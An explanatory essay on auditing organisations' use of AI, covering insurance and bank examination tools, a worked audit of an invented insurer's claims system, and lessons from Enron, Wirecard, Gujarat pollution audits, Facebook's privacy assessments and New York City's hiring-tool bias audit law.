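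State regulators supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. Such questions were already part of routine bank examinations by June, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026).

American state insurance regulators coordinate their work through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which has drafted forms for examining insurers' AI (*AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot*, 2026). An insurer first counts its AI systems in each area of business, such as pricing and claims. Regulators can then ask how the insurer governs these systems, how it tests the high-risk ones and what data they use. NAIC minutes (2026) show 12 states taking part in a trial of the forms, some of them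 within ordinary examinations.

One weakness of the draft forms is that each insurer decides which of its systems are high-risk. Regulators can ask how it decided, but an insurer that underestimates a system's risk may never have to describe that system in detail. A completed form also doesn't prove that its answers are true. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* advises insurers to have proof that controls work in practice, which matches the distinction auditors make between a control's design and its operation.

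### Deciding what to audit at the insurer

Suppose the board of the invented insurer hires an outside auditor to examine its use of AI in claims over one calendar year. The audit has to cover the whole handling of a claim, not just the software, from the moment the claim arrives until the customer receives the money or gives up. That includes the contractors who review some of the files and the team that handles complaints.

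The auditor asks for an inventory and receives a list of two systems, the claims system and a fraud-scoring tool. The auditor can check whether the entries are accurate by comparing them with the systems, but this won't reveal any systems missing from the list. Finding those requires evidence from outside the list, such as invoices from software companies, records of network traffic to AI services, and conversations with employees. The invoices reveal a chatbot that drafts refusal letters, and the network records show that some employees paste claims into a free AI service.

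For each system, the inventory should record the supplier, the inputs and outputs, the degree of automation and the controls that apply, as the law firm Foley & Lardner recommends in *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. The NAIC draft defines a system that suggests an answer to a human decision-maker as "augmentation" and one that works without human intervention as "automation". The insurer would describe its claims system as augmentation, but if the reviewers approve everything unread, it is closer to automation. The auditor should therefore leave the automation entry open until the tests of human review are complete.

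The auditor next draws up criteria from the policy, the law and the insurer's own promises, and agrees them with the board before seeing any results, so that nobody can dispute afterwards what counts as failure. Some promises, such as "A person reviews each decision", are too vague to test. The auditor and the board replace this one with a requirement that an employee with the power to overturn the recommendation read the file before the insurer sends its decision. They also require that decisions follow the policy's terms, that nobody change the model's instructions without approval and a test, and that the insurer find and correct wrongful refusals.

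### What the insurer can't know about its model

Some of the evidence belongs to the developer. The insurer can investigate some questions itself, but for others it has to take the developer's word or find other evidence.

| Question about the bought model | What the insurer can find out |
|---|---|
| How accurate is it on this insurer's claims? | It can measure this directly |
| Which version produced a recommendation? | It can log this if the developer labels its versions |
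| Has the model changed under the same label? | It can rerun a fixed set of old claims and look for differences, though small changes may escape |
| What data did the developer train it on? | Usually only what the developer chooses to disclose |
| Does it have a harmful tendency that ordinary claims don't bring out? | Very little, so it depends on tests by the developer and outside evaluators |
| Who at the developer can read the claim files? | Only what the contract and the developer's audit reports reveal |

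Insurers raised the same difficulty when they commented on the NAIC draft. One company warned that it might not be able to provide the requested details about data for systems it licenses from others. The NAIC's summary of the comments also notes that general-purpose models lack records of where their training data came from.

The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies accept that a seller may withhold code, data or methods. They still expect a bank to learn what it can about the product's design and to monitor the results. This approach works well for checking accuracy, because the insurer has thousands of past claims to test, but not for finding rare or concealed behaviour, which might not appear in any of those claims.

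The developer may have had its own audit. Auditors have long relon reports from audits of suppliers, because firms outsourced payroll and computing long before they bought AI. The insurer's auditor first checks whether the report covers the service that the insurer buys. A SOC 2 report, a common kind of audit report on a supplier's controls, may cover data security but not whether the model's answers are right. The insurer's auditor also checks whether the developer's auditor tested the controls in operation or only considered their design, and what failures they found.

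If the developer's report runs to 30 September and the insurer's year ends on 31 December, nobody has examined the last three months. The auditor can ask the developer whether anything changed, but the developer's answer alone is the weakest kind of evidence. Such reports are also often written on the assumption that customers do certain things themselves, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave. If the insurer left those accounts open, its claim files may be exposed even though the developer did everything in the report.

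The auditor may reasonably rely on a good report from the supplier for how the developer protects data, up to the end of the period the report covers. The report can't support a conclusion about how the insurer uses the model, because the developer's auditor never saw the insurer's instructions or staff. To get more evidence, the insurer needs rights in its contract, such as notice of changes and access to test results. An article in Coverager by the head of a company that sells AI to insurers lists audit rights among the subjects in the NAIC's earlier bulletin on AI. A small insurer may struggle to obtain such rights from a very large developer. If it can't obtain them, its auditor should report that the evidence is missing and not rely on the developer's marketing instead.

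### Testing the system and its reviewers

The auditor begins the fieldwork with a walkthrough, following one claim from start to finish and asking each person who handles it what they do. The auditor finds that a manager in the claims department can edit the model's live instructions without anyone else's involvement. This is a design fault regardless of how managers have used that access.

The system's log shows 14 changes to the instructions during the year. Nine have an approval and a test result on file. The other five have neither, including the May instruction to refuse any claim with a missing receipt, although the policy accepts a bank statement instead.

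To find out what that change did, the auditor looks at the claims it affected. Since May, the insurer has refused 12,000 claims because of a missing receipt. The auditor draws 200 of them at random and asks experienced claims assessors to decide them again without seeing the original decisions. The assessors find that 60 of the 200 included an acceptable bank statement and were otherwise valid. That suggests about 3,600 wrongful refusals, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2,800 to 4,400.

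The reviewers should have caught these. Here the auditor can fault the design from the quota alone, because it leaves reviewers too little time to read the files. Planting wrong recommendations in the queue would add little at this point. But a few teams may have ignored the quota and read the files properly, so the auditor still checks the records of how often reviewers opened a file and how often they disagreed with the system.

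An auditor also needs to check whether reviewers can use their authority to overturn recommendations. Suppose a reviewer can approve a recommendation with one click, but has to write an explanation and get a manager's signature to overturn it. Every reviewer formally has the power to disagree, but doing so makes the quota even harder to meet. Morrison Foerster describe a related idea in the OCC's framework, that people who monitor an automated system, rather than approving each action, should have the practical ability to intervene as well as the authority. The same test makes sense for people who approve each decision.

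Before reporting a failure, an auditor looks for another control that might have made up for it. The insurer points to its complaints team. Of the customers whose claims the insurer had refused over a receipt, 400 complained, and the team reversed the decision for 370 of them. The team evidently does its job, but it has corrected only about a tenth of the estimated wrongful refusals, because most customers never complained. A reversal rate above 90 per cent should also have alerted someone to a fault in the original decisions, but nobody sent the figures to the people who write the model's instructions.

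The auditor can conclude that the insurer didn't have effective control over its claims decisions from May to December. The instructions contradicted the policy, the reviewers had no time to read the files, and the complaints team caught only a small share of the errors. Under the terms agreed with the board, the statement that a person reviews each decision was false. The auditor can be quite confident in these findings because they rest on complete logs and a random sample.

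The auditor should separate the weaker parts of the conclusion from the rest. The network records may have missed employees who used the free service on their own phones, so the inventory may be incomplete. The auditor relied on someone else's report for the security of claim files at the developer, and that report's coverage ended in September. The audit also does not show whether the model has tendencies that these claims did not bring out.

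### What proved hard at AstraZeneca

A real case gives a better idea of the obstacles than the invented insurer, which has one claims department and a complete set of logs. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) is based on 12 months of observing AstraZeneca, a multinational drug company, as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its AI. The audit was ethics-based, meaning that it assessed whether the company's past or present behaviour was consistent with stated moral principles, in this case those AstraZeneca had already adopted for its use of data and AI.

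Earlier research on such audits had concentrated on technical matters, such as how to measure fairness or present the results. At AstraZeneca, the main difficulties were ones that any large company faces in governing itself, such as applying the same standards throughout a decentralised organisation. If the insurer owned subsidiaries in six countries, each with its own claims department and software, one might record every change to its instructions and another none, and the auditor could not simply add up the results.

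Deciding what the audit should cover was also hard. A company that counts every statistical formula as AI will have too much to examine, but a narrow definition may leave out a simple program used for important decisions. The OCC's idea of ranking systems by their consequences helps, but someone first has to know what all the systems do.

AstraZeneca also had to explain the new requirements to its staff and persuade them to change how they worked. How staff work affects the evidence available, because an auditor can inspect a log only if someone kept it. A firm that begins to prepare a month before the audit may have few records from the rest of the year.

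The last difficulty was measuring outcomes. A company can count the employees it has trained and the projects it has reviewed, but neither number measures whether anyone was treated better as a result. Mökander and Floridi studied one company, which had chosen to be audited, and their study describes the process but does not establish that the audit improved the company's AI. An insurer can measure outcomes more easily, because it can reopen a sample of refused claims and count how many it should have paid.

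## What has the auditing of companies achieved and missed?

Audits of accounts, pollution and factories have a much longer record than AI audits like AstraZeneca's. Some failed so badly that investigators worked out what went wrong, and economists have run a large randomised experiment on pollution audits in India.

### Enron and the law that followed

Enron, an energy company in Houston, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after hiding much of its debt in separate entities. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could leave such an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if outside investors controlled the entity and put in at least 3 per cent of its capital. One entity, Chewco, had too little outside money to qualify. In November 2001, Enron corrected its accounts for Chewco and other arrangements, which removed nearly $600 million from the profit it had reported for 1997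 to 2000.

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved those accounts. Andersen said that Enron had withheld documents about Chewco, but Andersen also risked losing large fees if it challenged Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and they kept Enron. Carl Bass, a partner who advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. After Enron complained, Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron.

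Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Managers of listed companies must now report every year on whether their internal controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls. The Act bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires the auditor, though the company still pays the fee. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that inspects auditors under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator.

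The Act's effects are hard to measure because most of it applied to all listed companies at once. Researchers have therefore looked for gaps in its coverage. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared small companies above and below the size threshold for filing the internal control report. Companies that had to file it stated their profits more cautiously, but they paid their auditors more and lost market value overall. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the PCAOB could not inspect because their governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in internal controls. Countries that admit inspectors may also differ from the others in other ways, but the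 result suggests that auditors work harder when someone may check their work.

John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). They found that financial reporting seemed to have improved, though the research did not firmly establish that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was the cause.

### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB's inspectors call an audit deficient when the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still be right, so the deficiency rate isn't the share of companies with false accounts. Ho and Flook (2026) point out in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that inspectors choose most of the audits they inspect because those audits look risky. The rate therefore doesn't describe the average audit either.

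In 2025 the inspectors examined parts of 780 audits of listed companies. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the following rates.

| Auditors | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
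| Non-US firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |

Despite these improvements, more than two decades after the Act inspectors still found that almost a quarter of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence. Audits of brokerage firms were worse. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports faults in 66 per cent of those inspected in 2025.

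George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts the Big Four's figure. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), he calculates that a fall from 20 to 8 per cent would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. If earlier progress had simply continued, the rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent. EY's rate fell from 37 to 5 per cent in two years, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

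Kramer suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms see a draft of each inspection report and have 30 days to contest it, so the board may have removed findings that its staff had proposed. Kramer admits that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process confidential.

Other evidence suggests the same but doesn't prove it. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 28 disciplinary actions over audits in 2025 before the PCAOB's chair left in July, and five afterwards. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed to stop requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Internationally, the share of inspected audits with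 at least one fault rose slightly in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, although that survey covers different firms and regulators. If an overseer of AI auditors reported fewer faults each year, outsiders would likewise be unable to tell whether audits had improved or inspections had become more lenient, unless someone else repeated a sample of the inspections.

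### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. A trustee was supposedly looking after the money in Asian bank accounts. EY's German firm had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that for several years EY had not asked a Singapore bank to confirm directly that it held as much as €1 billion of the money. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

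Auditors routinely ask the bank, and its answer is useful because the bank has no reason to support the client's story. Similarly, the insurer's auditor should get the developer's audit report and the record of model versions directly from the developer, because a copy forwarded by the claims department is weaker evidence.

Wirecard also paid KPMG, the firm that came closest to exposing it, to carry out a special investigation after journalists published allegations of fraud. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not confirm whether a large part of Wirecard's revenue was real, because it had not received the records it needed. A firm paid by the company it examines therefore doesn't always report favourably. However, KPMG had no yearly contract as Wirecard's auditor to protect, and the allegations were already public.

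### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to undergo a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and sent the results to the state regulator. The scheme had several safeguards: a firm could audit a plant for no more than three years in a row, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

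Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) worked with the regulator in 2009 and 2010 to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants they studied around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules.

The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. In the second year the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these repeat measurements, called back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

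With a one-in-five chance of a back-check at each plant, an auditor's risk grows with every set of figures they invent. If the checks fall independently, an auditor who invents the figures for ten plants has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10) of escaping a back-check on all of them.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. The back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Some 73 per cent of the auditors' readings lay between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

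Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they too reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the scheme. Higher income alone can't explain it either, since a firm could have used the extra money to improve all its audits.

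Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, which dropped by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations, though with a wide margin of error. Air pollution showed no clear change. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the overall estimate, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollutants in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, which is a broader claim than the paper supports.

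The worst polluters made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

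### Which part of the experiment worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy bonuses together, so the experiment can't show how much each would have achieved alone.

The bonuses began only in the second year, which provides some weaker evidence of their separate effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started, with no similar jump at the other plants. If nothing else changed at the same time, the bonuses probably made auditors more accurate. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also had an effect of their own. Auditors who had recently faced one reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, where they had not expected anyone to check. No comparable evidence isolates the effects of random assignment or central payment.

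The economists argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take the higher fee and still skip the measurements if there were no back-checks. Back-checks would also have less effect without random assignment, because auditors could still win repeat business by being lenient.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, but they warn that the calculation rests on strong assumptions. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software that gives neither the auditor nor the regulator any choice in the assignment. However, the experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might start to collude with the auditors.

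Back-checks suit pollution audits because a second engineer can measure the same chimney. They would also suit part of the audit of the insurer. If an auditor has re-decided a sample of 200 refused claims, a second team could re-decide 40 of them without seeing the auditor's answers. The two would sometimes disagree in good faith, but an auditor who regularly found fewer wrongful refusals than the second team would have to explain why. Interviews are harder to repeat because the head of claims will have had time to prepare better answers.

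### When an audit examines the wrong thing

In August 2012 the Italian certification company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. About three weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of starting the fire, but many of the victims couldn't escape because of barred windows and locked exits.

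SA8000 covers child labour, wages, working hours and emergency safety, among other things, so it applied to the exits. But this kind of inspection relies on documents, interviews and a tour of the site, and doesn't replace an engineer's survey of the building or a fire drill with a full shift at work. RINA had also left the visit to a local subcontractor. A foreign buyer who saw the certificate learned that the factory had passed, but not how closely anyone had examined the exits.

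Audits of Facebook's privacy controls had a different flaw. In 2012 the company settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, that it had misled users about privacy. The settlement required an independent assessor to report on its privacy programme every two years for 20 years, and Facebook hired PwC. PwC concluded that the controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance for the period from February 2015 to February 2017.

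During that period Facebook learned that a researcher had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The data came from a personality quiz and covered as many as 87 million people, most of whom had never taken the quiz but had a Facebook friend who had.

The assessor had to judge whether the controls Facebook had chosen suited its business and were operating. That task did not include checking whether outside developers had misused data they already held, which mattered more to users. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray also criticised such assessments for relying on the company's own statements. The FTC's second settlement with Facebook, in 2019, forbids the assessor from relying mainly on managers' assertions and lets the FTC reject Facebook's choice of assessor.

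An auditor of the insurer could repeat the mistake by checking only the controls on the insurer's list. The auditor can avoid this by starting from possible harms, such as a medical letter reaching a stranger, and following the data wherever it ends up.

### What an audit promises

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks auditors promise and what they actually promise. A financial auditor gives reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, that the accounts contain no error large enough to mislead an investor. Many people take a clean report to mean that the company is honest or will survive.

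The gap between what an audit establishes and what people expect of it could be wide for AI. Suppose an insurer's auditor and board agree that the claims process passes if no more than 2 per cent of decisions are wrong. With 100,000 claims a year, the insurer could pass while deciding 2,000 wrongly. A customer who reads that an auditor has approved the insurer's AI will probably expect a correct decision on their own claim. Publishing the threshold next to the audit's conclusion would help. The US government's telecommunications and information agency, NTIA, considers it critical to disclose the scope and method of AI audits, especially while standards are unsettled (*Independent Evaluations*, 2024).

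Legal liability may widen the gap. NTIA cites a suggestion that AI audits should stay close to yes-or-no questions if auditors can be sued for false assurance. An auditor can easily say whether a reviewer approved each recommendation, and defend that answer in court. It is riskier to say whether the reviewers exercised judgement, though that is closer to what the customer wants to know.

### Choosing, paying and checking the auditor

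Enron, Wirecard, Facebook and, under the old rules, the Gujarat plants all paid their own auditors. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the auditee hired the auditor directly. When Congress was drafting the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, three former SEC chairmen asked it to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of AI developers disclose their financial ties to the auditee, work under standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. These rules would suit audits of deployers too, but auditors in Gujarat invented readings despite strict rules on paper. Disclosure and waiting periods probably won't be enough unless someone also repeats part of the auditors'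 work.

Random assignment has a drawback when the company being audited is complicated. An auditor may need months to understand the insurer's software, contractors and records, and a new firm every year would have to learn all this again. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. They also note that audit firms have a stronger reason to protect their reputations when the market consists of a few large firms, but that American experience suggests this isn't enough without oversight.

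An auditor's independence doesn't make up for poor access to evidence. Even an auditor appointed and paid by a regulator would have failed to discover that Wirecard's cash was missing if it had accepted screenshots as evidence. Auditors therefore need the right to contact banks, developers and contractors directly.

### Should AI auditors be private or public?

The main argument for public auditors is that they don't depend on the auditee for their next contract. A public body can also employ staff with security clearances and have legal powers to demand evidence. However, governments hire slowly and may struggle to match the salaries of AI companies. Private firms can grow faster and specialise, but if the auditee selects them, they have a reason to be lenient.

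Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared auditing arrangements in nine cases, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could seriously harm outsiders, risks were uncertain, checks were costly or intrusive, and the information was sensitive. They were also more involved where a few firms dominated the market, since a public body can manage a small number of auditees. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could examine governance and security, and run tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs. The researchers estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might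 need hundreds of public staff.

The comparison shows how governments have divided the work, but not which division catches more failures, because Stein and colleagues didn't measure effectiveness. They assumed that an arrangement works when it fits the conditions of its industry.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. They would add an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. But the PCAOB is itself exposed to political risk. Canadian Accountant reports that it survived a serious attempt to abolish it and then lost 9 per cent of its budget and about 5 per cent of its staff. Keeping audits in public hands wouldn't remove this risk, because a fully public auditor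 could suffer the same cuts.

By Stein and colleagues' criteria, most deployers look better suited to private auditors under public oversight, because there are thousands of them and checking an insurer's refusals, for example, doesn't usually involve state secrets. The case for using a public auditor would be stronger for a hospital or ministry whose system could endanger many people.

However, companies do not have to choose their own private auditors. An insurance regulator could charge insurers fixed fees based on their size, assign each insurer an auditor for three years, and have its own staff repeat a fifth of the file reviews. This would combine the main features of the Gujarat scheme with enough time for auditors to learn the business. Nobody has tested such an arrangement on firms that use AI. If the regulator acted only on the most extreme reports, as Gujarat's mostly did, an insurer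 that wrongly refused a moderate number of claims would have little reason to change.

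## What have audits and certificates of AI users shown so far?

Nobody has tried the Gujarat scheme on firms that use AI, but New York City has tried something simpler. Under its Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the software. The city began to enforce the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Most employers rent their hiring tools from a vendor, so they are in much the same position as the invented insurer. The legal duty falls on them rather than on the vendor.

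### What a bias audit calculates

The auditor compares how the tool treats applicants of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool picks applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members that the tool advances. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of the group that scored above the median. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

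Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and usually leads to a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the published figure.

The calculation leaves out applicants who don't state their sex or race. To estimate how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the missing applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had either rejected or selected every one of them. If another 50 people in the example gave no sex and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, and their impact ratio from 0.53 to 1.2. Under this deliberately extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the impact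 ratios in the published audits that disclosed such gaps could fall below 0.8. If the missing applicants instead resembled the known ones in sex and race, but the tool had rejected them all, 28 per cent would fall below 0.8.

The researchers collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, while 16 per cent used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. In some of the reports that used test data, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the ratios can't have measured the tool's effect on real people.

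### What the ratios leave out about the employer

An employer may post an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring. The rules let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool, including records for different jobs. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. In 62 per cent of the audits they couldn't identify the job either.

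Pooling can also make bias disappear. In this invented example, one tool screens applicants for two jobs.

| | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 (white applicants) |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 (Black applicants) |
| Both jobs together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a milder version of this in real data. They obtained about 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played short online games, and a model decided whether to recommend them based on how they played. Across all the applications, the tool recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants. The ratio of the two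 rates is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

The researchers then looked at each position separately, which is how American law assesses discrimination in hiring. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6 per cent had an impact ratio below 0.8 that was also statistically significant, even after a correction for the number of positions tested. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. Only 40 per cent of applicants had stated their race, so the researchers think the true extent is greater. The vendor had tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

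Pymetrics built each of those models using the gameplay of at least 50 of the employer's current staff as examples of success, so the employer's choice of staff helped to determine who would pass. Employers also used the results differently, with some dividing applicants into two groups and others into five. Two firms could therefore use the same service and appear in the same pooled audit, yet treat applicants quite differently. According to Bana in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), the legal risk lies with the firm that hires, whatever the result of the vendor's audit.

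A bias audit also covers only the tool's output, so nobody checks what recruiters do with it, even though the employer's use of the tool decides whether the law applies. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers with identical models can therefore have different legal duties. To check how the tool is used, an auditor would have to watch recruiters at work or compare their decisions with the tool's recommendations, but the audit requires neither.

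Even a thorough audit of one employer would miss harm that builds up across several. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4 per cent of people who applied for ten positions screened by pymetrics were turned down for all ten, more than chance would predict. But in Kline and colleagues' experiment with fictitious applicants, rejections by different companies looked independent. Even if each employer in the pymetrics data had a defensible process, someone who applied for ten positions could have had far fewer than ten real chances.

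### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits. The students searched as a keen applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and 11 employers had posted both.

The evidence doesn't show that about 95 per cent of the employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. It might still be waiting for an auditor, or have an audit that it chose not to publish. It might have sent its notices by email, or put the documents where the students didn't find them. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell them apart from the rest. Wright and colleagues call this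 "null compliance". As a result, they could count only the employers that complied.

The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, which is a lawful way to avoid the audit.

There is reason to suspect that the published audits were the flattering ones. They contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, failed the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down its report before the study began, and an archived copy contained ratios below 0.8. (Gerchick and colleagues' figure of 53 per cent looks much worse, but it counts audits with at least one low ratio, and their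 sample was larger and later.)

Hiding a bad audit result can make financial sense. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit based on the published figures could cost far more. Employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason not to publish them. A public register of audits would help, but it would need a companion list of employers that use the tools covered by the law. Without that list, readers couldn't tell whether an employer with no audit on the register had failed to publish one or didn't use such a tool, which is already the problem with audits posted on employers' websites.

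### How the city enforced the law

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) was responsible for enforcing the law. DCWP told the City Council that it hadn't received many complaints about the law and would take an "education-first approach". It received two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

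The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how DCWP had handled the law over those two years and published the results in December 2025. The auditors tested the complaints system by calling the city's public helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints was therefore weak evidence of how employers behaved. Applicants also rarely know enough to complain, since an employer that breaks the law may never tell them that it used a tool.

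The auditors then repeated some of DCWP's work, much as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews but hadn't used it, and it hadn't consulted the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so their firm gains from stricter enforcement.

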